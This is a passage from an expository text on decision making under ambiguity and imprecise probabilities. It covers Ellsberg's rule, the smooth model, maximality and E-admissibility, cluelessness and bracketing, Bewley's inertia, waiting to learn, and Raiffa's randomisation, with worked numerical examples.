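Ellsberg proposed a slightly different rule. His agent has a best estimate of the probabilities but does not fully trust it. If ρ is her confidence in the estimate, from 0 to 1, an option is worth

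V(f) = ρ × (expected value of f on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lower expectation of f).

Suppose she estimates that the three colours are equally likely and has a confidence ρ of 1/4. The four bets are then worth 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4, which again gives the common pattern. If a few draws raise her confidence to 3/4, they are worth 2, 1.5, 3.5 and 4. The order is the same, but she is now much closer to indifferent within each pair. As ρ approaches 1, she becomes an ordinary maximiser of expected value.

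Ellsberg imagined a defender of Savage objecting that the rule counts bad possibilities twice, since the best estimate already gives them the weight they deserve. His agent replies that she would back her estimate if they were betting pennies, but when the stakes are high she also wants to know how much she might reasonably expect to lose. She is willing to give up some expected value for options that depend less on an estimate she doesn't trust, and she can do this without predicting the worst. Her reply seems fair if she has other reasons to distrust the estimate, but weaker if she distrusts it only because it is hers.

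Each of these rules combines a set of distributions with an attitude towards it, and it may be impossible to tell the two apart from choices alone. Suppose an agent thinks the chance of blue is between 0 and 2/3 and uses α-maxmin with α = 1/4. She values the bet on blue at 1 and the bet on red or yellow at 3. A second agent, who thinks the chance of blue is between 1/6 and 1/2 and uses maxmin expected utility, assigns the same values and will make the same choices in the urn. So a set derived from someone's preferences, as Gilboa and Schmeidler derive it, is not simply a record of the person's evidence. Binmore and colleagues avoid the problem by using what they call the objective version of maximin, in which the set contains every distribution consistent with the known facts.

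In 2005, Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published the smooth model, which separates belief from attitude by giving each its own function. The agent assigns a weight μ(p) to each distribution p, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes each expected value through an increasing function φ before averaging:

V(f) = Σ μ(p) · φ(E_p(f)), summed over the distributions p.

The weights represent her beliefs about which distribution is correct, while the shape of φ represents her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, she behaves as though she had averaged the distributions into one. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as expected value rises, a fall in expected value hurts her more than an equal rise helps, so she dislikes ambiguity. If φ grows steeper, she likes ambiguity. As φ becomes ever more concave, her choices approach maxmin expected utility over the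 distributions with positive weight.

Suppose the clinic gives a weight of one half each to cure rates of 20% and 90%, and φ is the square root. The new treatment scores (√0.2 + √0.9)/2, or about 0.698, and the old one scores √0.5, or about 0.707. The clinic therefore keeps the old treatment, although the new one has the higher average cure rate, at 55%. (If it could divide its patients, it would do better still by giving some of them each treatment.)

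Unlike maxmin expected utility, the smooth model takes every distribution into account, not only the worst one. But it needs the weights μ, and by assumption the clinic has no reason to weight one part of the range more heavily than another. Knight and Keynes would presumably ask where the weights come from. A Bayesian would instead object that an agent who has the weights can work out a single probability for every outcome, and should use it. The model is therefore most plausible for someone who has rough opinions about which distribution is right but doesn't trust them enough to average the distributions into one.

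### Rules that only exclude options

Choosing a value for α or a shape for φ commits the agent to an attitude that her evidence does not supply. Other theorists would rather leave her with several permitted options. Three rules do this, and each of them excludes an option f on different grounds:

- Interval dominance excludes f if some other option has a lower expectation above f's upper expectation.
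- Maximality excludes f if some other option has a higher expected value than f under every distribution in the set.
- E-admissibility excludes f if, under every distribution in the set, some option has a higher expected value than f. It does not have to be the same option each time.

The last rule is the same as permitting f only if it has the highest expected value, or ties for it, under at least one distribution. In *Decision making under severe uncertainty & applications in classification and risk analysis*, Troffaes credits maximality to the economist Amartya Sen and the statistician Peter Walley, among others, and E-admissibility to the philosopher Isaac Levi, though he finds forerunners as early as Condorcet and Pascal.

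*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example that distinguishes the three rules. A coin's chance of heads is between 28% and 70%, and the agent has six options.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected value if heads is 28% | Expected value if heads is 70% | Permitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | All three rules |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 | All three rules |
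| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | All three rules |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Interval dominance and maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | Interval dominance only |

Option 4 is worth at most 2.30, while option 5 is always worth 2.35, so even interval dominance excludes option 4. Interval dominance does not exclude option 6, because option 6's range overlaps with the range of every other option. But option 1 is worth at least 0.02 more than option 6 whatever the chance of heads, so maximality excludes option 6. The two rules differ here because interval dominance compares option 6's highest value with option 1's lowest, even though the coin would need two different biases at once to produce both values.

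Option 5 is maximal because no single option beats it at every probability in the range. It is not E-admissible because it is never the best option. Option 2 is best when the chance of heads is below 40%, option 3 is best from 40% to two thirds, and option 1 is best above that. Options 2 and 3 tie at 40%, where each is worth 2.4.

In every problem, all E-admissible options are maximal, and all maximal options survive interval dominance. An E-admissible option is best under some distribution, so no rival can beat it under every distribution, which makes it maximal. If one option's lower expectation is above another's upper expectation, the first has the higher expected value under every distribution, so maximality also excludes the second. Interval dominance is the easiest of the three rules to compute. For n options it requires 2n lower or upper expectations, while maximality requires n²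 − n (12 and 30 for the coin), so Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a first filter.

Under all three rules, narrowing the credal set can only reduce the number of permitted options. Maxmin expected utility usually selects a single option, even when the agent knows nothing. Its choice is always maximal but need not be E-admissible. In the coin example, it selects option 5, which is not best under any distribution.

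Troffaes thinks this may count against option 5. An agent who picks option 2 with a probability of 20% and option 3 with a probability of 80% can expect 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is more than the 2.35 she gets from option 5. But if she can randomise, this mixture is one of her options, and maximality excludes option 5 too. If she can't, the objection relies on comparing option 5 with an option she doesn't have. In general, maximality and E-admissibility agree when there are only two options. They also agree when every mixture of the options is available and the credal set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its distributions.

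All three rules allow both the common choices in Ellsberg's urn and the opposite ones, so they do not explain why most people make the common ones. They also leave the agent with a set of permitted options and no rule for choosing among them. The philosopher Jon Williamson sees this as paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that sets of probabilities were introduced partly to represent options that an agent cannot compare, so such options are to be expected. An agent can also add a second rule for choosing among the permitted options. Bewley would have her keep the status quo, while Levi would have her find the E-admissible options and then compare their worst cases, which leads to option 3 in the coin example.

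### Splitting the clinic's patients

Suppose the clinic can give the new treatment to any share s of its patients and the old one to the rest. If m is the new treatment's average cure rate under some distribution, the expected cure rate across all patients is

0.5 + s(m − 0.5).

This is highest if everyone gets the new treatment when m is above 0.5, and if nobody does when m is below 0.5. When m is exactly 0.5, every split gives the same result. The clinic's credal set is convex and contains distributions with an average of exactly 0.5, and every split ties for best under those distributions. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore permit every split.

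Now suppose the clinic knows that the new treatment cures either 20% or 90% of patients, and its credal set contains only two distributions, each assigning probability 1 to one of the rates. Splitting the patients equally between the treatments has an expected cure rate of 35% under the first distribution and 70% under the second. Any other split does better under one and worse under the other, so the equal split is maximal. But it isn't E-admissible. Giving everyone the old treatment is best at 20%, giving everyone the new treatment is best at 90%, and the set contains no third distribution under which a split would be best, so the clinic can't hedge if it follows E-admissibility.

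The split is never better than tied, so one might suspect that this is only a quirk of ties. Troffaes has an example in which the middle option can be strictly best. A company expects demand to rise with a probability between 50% and 80%. Its profits, in thousands of pounds, are:

| | Demand rises | Demand stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Buy machinery | 440 | 260 |
| Use overtime | 420 | 300 |
| Do nothing | 370 | 370 |

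Doing nothing is best at a probability of 50%, overtime is best between about 58% and 67%, and buying machinery is best at 80%. If the set contains only 50% and 80%, overtime is maximal but not E-admissible. Adding 65% to the set makes overtime E-admissible.

Under E-admissibility, it matters whether the credal set is convex. Levi argued that it should be, because an agent torn between two opinions should also leave open the compromises between them. But a compromise can introduce a belief that neither side holds. Suppose one doctor thinks each patient on a new treatment has a 20% chance of recovery, another thinks it is 90%, and both think that one patient's recovery has no bearing on another's. Averaging their probabilities gives each patient a 55% chance of recovery, but gives two patients a 42.5% chance of both recovering, rather than the roughly 30% that independence would imply.

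This correlation makes sense for a single agent who is unsure which rate is correct, because one recovery is evidence for the higher rate. But if the set represents two opinions that nobody has a basis for combining, adding their average goes beyond the evidence. Maximality avoids this problem because an option that does better than another under two distributions also does better under every average of them. This is a practical reason to prefer maximality when nobody can say whether the averages belong in the set.

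### Clueless about the long run

Permissive rules work well when they leave only a few options, but are much less useful when they leave almost all of them. Some philosophers think the second case is normal for anyone who cares about all the consequences of their actions. Saving a child's life today affects who is born in later generations, how fast an economy grows, and much else. These effects may be far larger than the immediate benefit, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad on balance. Philosophers call this cluelessness.

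Hilary Greaves distinguished simple from complex cluelessness in 2016. In a simple case, the agent has no reason to expect the unforeseen effects to favour one option over another. Helping a stranger across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but not helping might do the same, so it seems reasonable to treat the two possibilities as cancelling out. In a complex case, there are real arguments on both sides. A larger population may bring both more inventors and more pollution, and nobody has a defensible way to weigh the two.

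In 2021, Andreas Mogensen applied maximality to complex cases, comparing a donation to a charity that distributes mosquito nets against malaria with one to a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Judged by immediate effects, the malaria charity does far more good. But a reasonable credal set would contain some distributions under which the malaria charity's long-run effects are worse than the other charity's by more than this difference, so neither donation has the higher expected value under every distribution. Maximality therefore permits someone who cares impartially about all consequences to give to either charity.

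The immediate benefits matter little here, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the malaria charity is ahead by 9 units on the effects that people can estimate, and the expected difference in long-run effects ranges from −1,000 to 1,000 across the credal set, then the total difference ranges from −991 to 1,009. If the charity's immediate advantage were a hundred times larger, at 900 units, the range would still start at −100. Maximality would not require the donation until that advantage was above 1,000. The same reasoning applies to most choices that affect other people.

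The other rules are not much help. With two options, E-admissibility agrees with maximality, and interval dominance excludes even less. Maxmin expected utility does favour one charity, but its choice depends on how disastrous each charity's far-future effects are in the worst case within the credal set, which is what the donor knows least about.

A critic can treat Mogensen's result as a refutation. If a theory doesn't rank preventing malaria above granting wishes, something is wrong with maximality, with the credal set, or with caring impartially about everything that will ever happen. Anthony DiGiovanni defends the indeterminate beliefs, arguing that the evidence about long-run effects doesn't support any precise estimate. He adds that neither the need to choose nor the convenience of having a precise estimate gives an agent reason to think one estimate is more accurate than another. If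 he is right, anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable should look for the mistake in the decision rule or in the values.

In 2025, DiGiovanni, Sylvester Kollin and colleagues proposed a different decision rule, called bracketing, in which the agent sets aside the effects she is clueless about and decides based on the rest. Roughly, she divides the consequences according to whom they affect. She then looks for groups of people for whom one option has the higher expected value under every distribution, and makes each group as large as she can while this remains true. If the same option is better for all these largest groups, she should choose it. In Mogensen's case, the people who would catch malaria clearly benefit from the nets. Adding the people of the far future makes the comparison indeterminate, so she leaves them out and gives to the malaria charity.

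This matches what most donors already think, but one problem is that the largest groups may disagree. Suppose a project helps people today by 9 units and harms later generations by somewhere between 5 and 15. The overall effect ranges from −6 to 4, so the agent is clueless about the total. The effects on people today count in favour of the project and the effects on later generations count against it, so bracketing gives no answer.

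The result can also depend on how the agent groups the consequences. If she groups them by individual person, the children who would catch malaria form a group of their own. If she groups them by country and counts all its future inhabitants, every group includes long-run effects, and she may have no group left to base her decision on. Assigning equal weights to states has a similar problem, since the result can depend on how the agent lists the states.

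Comparing options two at a time can also lead to a cycle. In the next table, each question mark stands for an expected benefit that could be anything from −10 to 10, and the three unknown values are unrelated.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | ? | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | ? |
| C | ? | 0 | 1 |

Between A and B, the agent can compare the benefits only for group 1, so bracketing favours A. Between B and C, she can compare them only for group 2, so it favours B. Between C and A, she can compare them only for group 3, so it favours C. These preferences form a cycle. A defender of bracketing could restrict the rule to choices between two options, or accept that it sometimes gives no answer when there are more.

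The most basic objection is that bracketing ignores the largest effects. The donor admits that the far future matters as much as the present and that her choice will probably affect it more, but then leaves it out of her decision. Defenders can answer that a consideration that gives no guidance should not stop her from acting on one that does. This answer is persuasive as advice about how to choose. It is less clear that it shows the malaria charity is better overall, though bracketing may not need to claim that.

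A Bayesian will say that the donor should act on her best guess. Whatever she does will trade off the near future against the far future, so she may as well make that trade-off deliberately and consistently. If her best guess is that the long-run effects cancel out, she can treat complex cluelessness as ordinary uncertainty with an average of zero, which leaves the malaria charity ahead by 9, and she should support it.

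But her guess need not be zero, and small changes in it can outweigh everything she knows about the present. If she thinks the nets do 20 units of harm in the long run, the total is −11 and she should support the other charity. If she thinks they do 20 units of good, the total is 29. Ellsberg's cautious agent worried that his best guess might change almost hourly with his mood. The donor has more reason to worry about this, because she is guessing about the next thousand years.

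The best-guess view keeps one advantage despite DiGiovanni's argument. A donor who uses maximality will also end up giving to one charity or the other, so she avoids an arbitrary belief only by making an arbitrary choice. She is right to leave the number open if beliefs should only reflect what the evidence supports, but a guess may serve her better if beliefs are mainly a tool for acting consistently. She could write the guess down and change it only when she learns something relevant. That would keep her moods from affecting it, but would not make it better supported.

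## Abstaining by keeping the status quo or waiting

An agent whose credal set permits several options still has to do something. Hill reports that theorists have suggested keeping the status quo, putting the decision off, picking at random, or applying a second rule such as maxmin expected utility. The economist Truman Bewley developed the first suggestion in a 1986 discussion paper, published in 2002. He was trying to explain why wages and long-term contracts are so rigid, and he wrote that "exasperation and defeat" with the existing explanations led him to this theory. In his theory, an agent leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under every distribution in her credal set.

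### Bewley's theorem

Bewley starts from an agent's strict preferences, without assuming that she can compare every pair of options. He keeps the other usual assumptions. Her preferences are transitive, she never prefers an option to itself, and she always prefers to gain in one state if she loses in none. A small enough change in payoffs never removes a preference. Her preferences also satisfy the usual form of independence, which Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened. In symbols, the theorem is that there is a set C of probability distributions such that

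f ≻ g if and only if E_p(f) > E_p(g) for every p in C,

where f ≻ g means that she prefers f to g. Every distribution in C agrees with any probabilities that are objectively known. If C contains only one distribution, she is an ordinary maximiser of expected value.

The proof relies mainly on independence, which implies that her preference between f and g depends only on the differences between their payoffs. We can therefore describe all her preferences by listing the changes she would welcome. If she would welcome a change, she would also welcome half of it or twice as much, and if she would welcome each of two changes, she would welcome both together. A theorem in geometry then shows that her list contains exactly the changes that have a positive expected value under every member of some set of distributions.

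For the walker who puts the chance of rain between 20% and 60%, leaving the umbrella at home is worth between 1.8 less and 1.4 more than taking it. He therefore prefers neither option, and the theorem does not determine what he will do. With inertia, he takes the umbrella if he was already planning to take it and leaves it if he wasn't.

### Three versions of inertia

Bewley gives three versions of inertia, which differ in how a new option arrives. In the first, the agent has a lifetime plan that no other plan beats under every distribution, and then an option appears to which she had assigned a probability of zero. She changes her plan only if the new one is better under every distribution. If she does change, any plan that uses a later unexpected option has to beat the new plan in the same way.

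In the second version, she knows that new options will arrive. She plans to use one only if, when it becomes available, using it is better than ignoring it under every distribution. Some decision problems have no undominated plan that follows this rule. Bewley proves that such a plan exists if, roughly, the payoffs from each new option are independent of everything else in her life. An insurance policy would not meet this condition, because its value depends on what she already stands to lose.

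The third version assumes that nobody can plan for everything. The agent makes rough plans, and when an option she hadn't thought about appears, she uses it only if it looks like an improvement at that moment. Bewley gives an example to show that this can leave her worse off than necessary. Someone will earn 3 in a bad year or 5 in a good one, and puts the chance of a bad year between one sixth and one third. She can borrow against this income, and each extra unit she spends is worth less to her than the last. If she ignores the possibility of a later insurance offer, borrowing 2 is a reasonable plan. When the offer comes, she declines it, because buying it would make her worse off if the chance of a bad year is one sixth. But she could have borrowed slightly more at the start and planned to buy a little insurance if it became available. That plan would have been better under every distribution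 in her set, however unlikely the offer was.

He defends the third version by arguing that a sensible person with limited foresight might well behave this way, since it spares her from constantly changing her plans and from considering every new alternative. He makes no stronger claim for the other two versions. He writes that inertia is "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality". An agent who moved to an option she could not compare with her current one would be just as rational.

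Bewley considers a person rational if she uses reason and all her information to serve her own interests and values as well as she can. When she has no preference between two options, this standard does not favour either. But inertia does give her some protection, because it requires every move to be an improvement. If she moved freely among options she couldn't compare, she might pay for one of the moves and end up back where she started with less money.

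### What counts as the status quo

Suppose the clinic already uses the old treatment. The new one might cure fewer patients, so it isn't better under every distribution, and the clinic keeps the old one. Suppose a second clinic has the same evidence but already uses the new treatment. The old treatment isn't better under every distribution either, so this clinic keeps the new one. Under maxmin expected utility, both clinics would use the old treatment.

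The main objection to Bewley's rule is that patients at the two clinics are equally likely to recover on a given treatment, whatever each clinic did last year. Any costs of switching, such as retraining staff, belong in the payoffs. Once the table includes them, the fact that a clinic already uses a treatment seems to be no further reason to choose it. The clinic is as responsible for the results of continuing with a treatment as for the results of switching.

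The status quo can also be hard to identify. A clinic may have used the old treatment for years but signed a contract last week to introduce the new one in March. A clinic that opens tomorrow has no current treatment. Chambers and Melkonyan (2018), in *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets*, state Bewley's rule in a form that requires both a list of options and a status quo. If some options are better than the status quo under every distribution, the agent chooses one of these that no other option on the list beats. Otherwise she keeps the status quo. Without a status quo, the rule reduces to maximality.

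Strong precautionary principles face a parallel objection. They require a government to forbid an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that there are usually risks on every side, so such a principle, taken literally, forbids inaction as well. For example, a ban on a new pesticide may cause crops to fail or keep farmers using an older, more poisonous one. A defender can avoid this result by counting only the harms of new activities, but then has to explain which activities are new and why the harms of old ones matter less.

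In Bewley's first version of inertia, the status quo is what the agent was already planning to do, which may differ from what she is doing now. She compares any new option with that plan. The clinic that has signed the contract should therefore treat the switch in March as its status quo. If it hears about a third treatment in February, it should compare that treatment with the one it plans to switch to.

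This makes the rule easier to apply, but plans can be as arbitrary as habits. If the clinic's managers couldn't compare two treatments and chose the new one on a whim, later options now have to beat that choice. Bewley would accept this, because his theory doesn't predict which undominated option a person will choose, and he suspects that this indeterminacy is a real feature of human decisions. He may well be right about how people decide, but if clinics use the theory as advice, two of them can act rationally while giving identical patients different treatments. The managers of each clinic can say that their choice was permissible, but not that the evidence favoured it.

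Chambers and Melkonyan show that treating the status quo as chosen also changes what the theory predicts about trade. Earlier models gave each person a fixed endowment, and people with the same beliefs then often had no reason to bet with each other. They consider isolated farmers who can prepare for different kinds of weather. Suppose two farmers with identical land both put the chance of drought between 30% and 70%. One invests heavily in irrigation and the other doesn't, and neither plan beats the other at every probability in that range.

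Suppose the first farmer, by irrigating a little less, would gain 2 units in a wet year and lose 1 in a drought, while the second, by irrigating a little more, would gain 2 in a drought and lose 1 in a wet year. If both make the change, their total output rises by 1 unit whatever the weather. With a suitable agreement to share that gain, both are better off in every state, so both would leave the status quo even under Bewley's rule. The example shows that the lack of trade in earlier models depended partly on an assumption about where the status quo came from, though it doesn't refute inertia.

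### Refusing to trade with a complete ranking

An agent can also abstain because she prefers to. Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, studied an investor who can compare every pair of options. Under their assumptions, she ranks options as maxmin expected utility does. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, restate the main result that an investor who starts with certain wealth buys an asset if its price is below her lower expectation, sells it short if the price is above her upper expectation, and does neither if the price is in between.

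Suppose she thinks the probability of some event is between 0.3 and 0.6, and she can buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if it happens. If she buys at a price q, her lower expectation is 0.3 − q, which is positive only when q is below 0.3. If she sells at q, it is q − 0.6, which is positive only when q is above 0.6. Staying out is worth 0, so at any price between 0.3 and 0.6 she does nothing. (She may thereby turn down two bets, offered one after the other, that together would pay for sure.)

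An investor with a single probability stays out only when the price equals the bet's expected value. Risk aversion doesn't create a range of such prices. At any other price, a risk-averse investor who starts with certain wealth will still take a small position, because a small enough bet adds hardly any risk. Chateauneuf and Ventura found that Dow and Werlang's assumptions were stronger than necessary. It is enough that the investor is not risk-seeking and that the weights she gives to an event and its opposite, 0.3 and 0.4 in the example, never add up to more than 1.

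If she started with certain wealth, Bewley's agent would buy and sell at the same prices as the maxmin agent, but for a different reason. At a price of 0.45, the maxmin agent values both buying and selling at −0.15, so she prefers to stay out. Bewley's agent has no preference between buying, selling and staying out, and stays out only because of inertia.

The two also behave differently if the event would hurt them. Suppose the event is a fire that would cost the agent 1, and the bet is now insurance that covers the full loss. The table shows the price below which she will buy it.

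| | Loses nothing in a fire | Loses 1 in a fire |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Bewley's rule | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Without insurance, the maxmin agent's lower expectation is −0.6. With it, she is certain to lose only the premium, so she buys the policy at any price below 0.6. Bewley's agent compares the policy with staying uninsured. At any price above 0.3, the policy is worth less than its price under some distribution in her set, so she doesn't buy it. If she already had the policy, she would sell it only for more than 0.6.

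So caution about probabilities makes one agent eager to insure and the other reluctant. Bewley counts this reluctance in favour of his theory, because it might explain why many kinds of insurance don't exist. Homeowners who follow his rule would pay at most 0.3, while an insurer with the same beliefs would ask for more than 0.6. He suggested testing the theory by offering to trade small but real insurance contracts on an event such as job loss. The results would favour his theory over maxmin expected utility if people whose jobs were at risk would not pay as much as others asked. He admitted that such an experiment would be hard to interpret.

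### Waiting to learn

Neither explanation allows for the agent to learn more. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the prospect of learning can justify delaying an irreversible action. Suppose an irreversible project will yield 10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. The agent can wait to find out which before deciding, but waiting lowers the payoff by 1.

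| | Project is good | Project is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | −10 | 20p − 10 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then act only if it is good | 9 | −1 | 10p − 1 |

Waiting is better than never acting if p is above 0.1, and better than acting now if p is below 0.9. An agent should therefore wait if her value for p, or every value in her credal set, lies between 0.1 and 0.9, whatever her attitude to ambiguity. Under Bewley's rule, she should then leave the status quo of doing nothing and pay to find out.

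At p = 0.6, waiting is worth 5 and acting now is worth 2. People can easily miss the advantage of waiting if they compare acting now only with never acting, because acting now then seems better. Waiting is better here because acting is irreversible. If the agent could start the project, see how it was going, and cancel it for a total loss of 1, acting now would yield 10 or −1 and would be better than waiting.

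The argument for waiting is weaker if p could be anything from 0 to 1. Maxmin expected utility then favours never acting, because this guarantees 0 while waiting might lose 1. Bewley's rule favours the agent's existing plan. Minimax regret still favours waiting, which has a largest regret of 1, compared with 10 for each of the other options. Maxmin seems too cautious here, since it gives up a possible gain of 9 to avoid a fee of 1.

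The agent must also learn something by waiting. Suppose the investigation is right 80% of the time, and she acts only if the result is favourable. Waiting is then worth 8p − 2(1 − p) − 1 = 10p − 3, and it is the best option only if p is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the investigation is right 60% of the time, waiting is never better than both alternatives. This requirement limits how far the argument applies to Knightian uncertainty. A clinic can expect to learn a lot about a cure rate from a trial, but a government that delays a decision for a year may know no more about the chance of a war in twenty years' time, and may not even be able to say how much it expects to learn.

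### Confidence that rises with the stakes

People sometimes put off decisions even when they don't expect to learn anything. They pay fund managers whose advice isn't worth the fee, or they leave a pension choice for another month when all the relevant information is already available. Hill (2015), in *Confidence as a Source of Deferral*, attributes such cases to a lack of confidence. In his model, the more important a decision is, the more confidence an agent needs in her beliefs to make it.

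Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, illustrates the idea with an urn of black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Nine of fifteen draws with replacement have been black. The agent can take a bet that pays $15 if the next ball is black and costs her $10 if it is white. A second bet on the same draw pays $1.5 million or costs her $1 million. Both have a positive expected value if the chance of black is above 40%. If utility is proportional to money, Bewley's independence axiom requires her to treat the two bets alike, because the second is a scaled-up version of the first. Hill thinks it reasonable to accept the small bet and be undecided about the large one.

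In his theory, the agent has a series of credal sets, one inside another. The smallest contains only her best guess. The larger sets represent beliefs she holds with more confidence, because they rule out less. The importance of the decision determines which set she uses, and she then applies the same test as Bewley's agent.

Suppose she uses a range of 50% to 70% for the small bet and 30% to 80% for the large one. The small bet is worth at least $2.50 at every probability in its range, so she accepts it. The large bet is worth anything from −$250,000 to $1 million, so she is undecided. Hill allows different measures of importance, such as the largest possible loss or the largest possible difference between the options' payoffs.

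Hill's 2015 paper adds a fee for deferring. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. If some option is at least as good as the others under every distribution in the set that suits the stakes, she chooses it.
2. If there isn't one, she compares the fee with the psychological cost of making a decision without enough confidence. If the fee is smaller, she defers.
3. If the fee is at least as large as that cost, she decides using her best guess.

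Suppose that deciding on the large bet without enough confidence would feel as bad to her as losing $20,000. She would then pay an adviser $5,000 to decide for her, but if he asked for $50,000, she would decide for herself. Her best guess is that the chance of black is 60%, so she values the bet at $500,000 and takes it. If she had instead relied only on the beliefs in which she was confident and looked at the worst case, she would have refused. Hill compares the first approach to an entrepreneur who follows a gut feeling, and the second to a government that bases its climate policy only on full scientific certainties.

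Deferring for lack of confidence is different from paying for information. An agent who pays only for information, and would pay someone better informed to decide on a million-dollar bet, should also pay something, perhaps a fraction of a cent, for help with a ten-dollar bet on the same event. Hill's agent may be confident enough to decide on the ten-dollar bet herself, and then she won't pay anything. When she lacks confidence, Hill suggests that the value of deferring is the value of the expected information, after the fee, plus the cost of deciding. This could explain why people pay fund managers more than the managers' information is worth, and Hill suggests it may also explain some of the demand for horoscopes.

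The horoscope example shows why the theory explains deferral better than it justifies it. If deciding is unpleasant, paying to avoid it can be reasonable, just as paying someone to clean the house can be. But the adviser may know no more than the agent, in which case handing him the decision does not make a good result more likely. The idea that important decisions need better-supported beliefs is more plausible, but it also has a drawback. An agent who would accept each of 100,000 small bets on the same ball might hesitate over the large bet they add up to. Hill accepts this and weakens transitivity to allow it. He points out that someone may be happy to borrow $500 for an investment, and then another $500, but hesitate to borrow the whole $1,000 at once.

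### When abstaining is the worst option

Waiting can do more harm than the information is worth. If waiting reduces the payoff by 6 instead of 1 in the project example, it yields 4 if the project is good and −6 if it is bad. Waiting is then never the best option, and if p is between 0.4 and 0.6, it is worse than both acting now and never acting. At p = 0.5, waiting is worth −1 and the other two options are worth 0. Firefighters outside a burning house are in roughly this position. They might learn more about the building by waiting ten minutes, but by then it may be too late to use the information.

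Abstaining until more is known can also prevent anyone from learning more. If every clinic keeps its patients on the old treatment while waiting for evidence about the new one, nobody will find out how well the new one works. Giving the new treatment to some patients is partly a way to gather that evidence, and unlike the irreversible project, it can be stopped for later patients if the results are bad.

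The choice is clearest when the status quo is a disaster. Suppose a disease kills everyone who isn't treated, and a new drug saves somewhere between 5% and 80% of patients. Nobody can narrow the range, but the drug is better at every point in it, so even maximin and Bewley's rule recommend using it. But if 10% of untreated patients survive, the rules disagree. Maximin recommends withholding the drug, which avoids a possible loss of 5 percentage points but gives up a possible gain of 70. Minimax regret recommends giving it. Under Bewley's rule, a doctor who had been planning to give the drug should go ahead, and one who had not should leave the patient untreated.

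## Hedging by mixing or dividing options

An agent who can't justify a probability can also choose a mixture of options whose result depends less on that probability. The statistician Howard Raiffa made this point in a 1961 reply to Ellsberg, using a coin toss to mix the options.

### Raiffa's coin

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) describe a version of Ellsberg's two-urn problem in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*. One urn holds 49 white and 51 red balls. The other holds 100 balls, each green or yellow, in an unknown ratio. A player can bet on white, green or yellow. Many people bet on white because they know it wins 49% of the time.

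Raiffa's advice would be to toss a fair coin, then bet on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If g is the share of green balls, the chance of winning is

0.5g + 0.5(1 − g) = 0.5,

whatever g is. The coin therefore beats the bet on white, and the player doesn't need to know anything about the second urn.

Tossing a coin raises a similar problem in the urn with three colours, where a win is worth 6. Suppose the player tosses a coin to choose between the two popular bets, on red and on blue or yellow. Exactly one of these bets wins whichever ball is drawn, so the toss gives her an even chance of winning and is worth 3. The same is true of a toss between the two unpopular bets, on blue and on red or yellow. If she prefers each popular bet to its rival, it seems she should prefer the first toss to the second, but both offer the same chance of the same prize.

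Maxmin expected utility avoids the contradiction by allowing some mixtures to be worth more than the average of their parts. The popular bets have lower expectations of 2 and 4, which average to 3, so the toss between them adds nothing. The unpopular bets have lower expectations of 0 and 2, which average to 1, but the toss between them is worth 3. This is because the bet on blue does worst when the urn holds no blue balls, and the bet on red or yellow does worst when it holds no yellow ones, so each bet makes up for the other's worst case.

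Hedging by mixing is the idea behind Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either one, which economists often call uncertainty aversion. Suppose two bets pay (1, 0) and (0, 1) across two states, and the first state's probability could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Each bet's lowest expected payoff is 0.3. A half-and-half mixture has an expected payoff of 0.5 in both states, so its lowest expected payoff is 0.5.

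The maxmin rule always satisfies the axiom because, under any distribution, the mixture's expected value is an average of the two options' expected values, and neither of these can fall below its own minimum. The mixture does strictly better when no single distribution is worst for both options. Someone who likes ambiguity can violate the axiom. For example, an α-maxmin agent with α = 3/4 values each of the two bets at 0.6 and the mixture at 0.5.

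### When the coin lands first

Suppose the player tosses the coin and it lands heads. She now holds a bet on green, which is as ambiguous as it was before the toss. If she thinks the share of green balls is between 30% and 70%, this bet is worth 0.3 under maxmin (counting a win as 1), while the bet on white is worth 0.49. She would like to toss again, but another toss would leave her in the same position, and she may end up betting on white. Kuzmics and colleagues describe this as a problem of commitment. She can solve it by having someone else toss the coin and place the bet for her.

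Even with that arrangement, the value of the plan depends on how she calculates it. If she groups the possibilities by the ball, she has an even chance of winning whether it is green or yellow, so the plan is worth 0.5. If she groups them by the coin, heads gives her a bet on green and tails gives her a bet on yellow, each worth 0.3, so the plan is worth 0.3. The statistician Frank Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann assumed in 1963 that it makes no difference whether a random device comes before or after the uncertain event. Economists call this assumption the reversal-of-order axiom, and some doubt it.

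The calculation that gives 0.3 assumes that the urn holds only 30% green balls if the coin lands heads and only 30% yellow balls if it lands tails, but no single urn fits both descriptions. The calculation would be right if someone filled the urn after seeing the coin, and in that case tossing it would give the player no protection. Oechssler and Roomets (2020), in *Savage vs. Anscombe-Aumann*, point out that Savage's framework allows beliefs of this kind because it treats the result of the toss as part of the state. But if the ball has already been drawn when the coin is tossed, the player seems to have little reason to suspect a connection between the two.

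### Whether people want the coin

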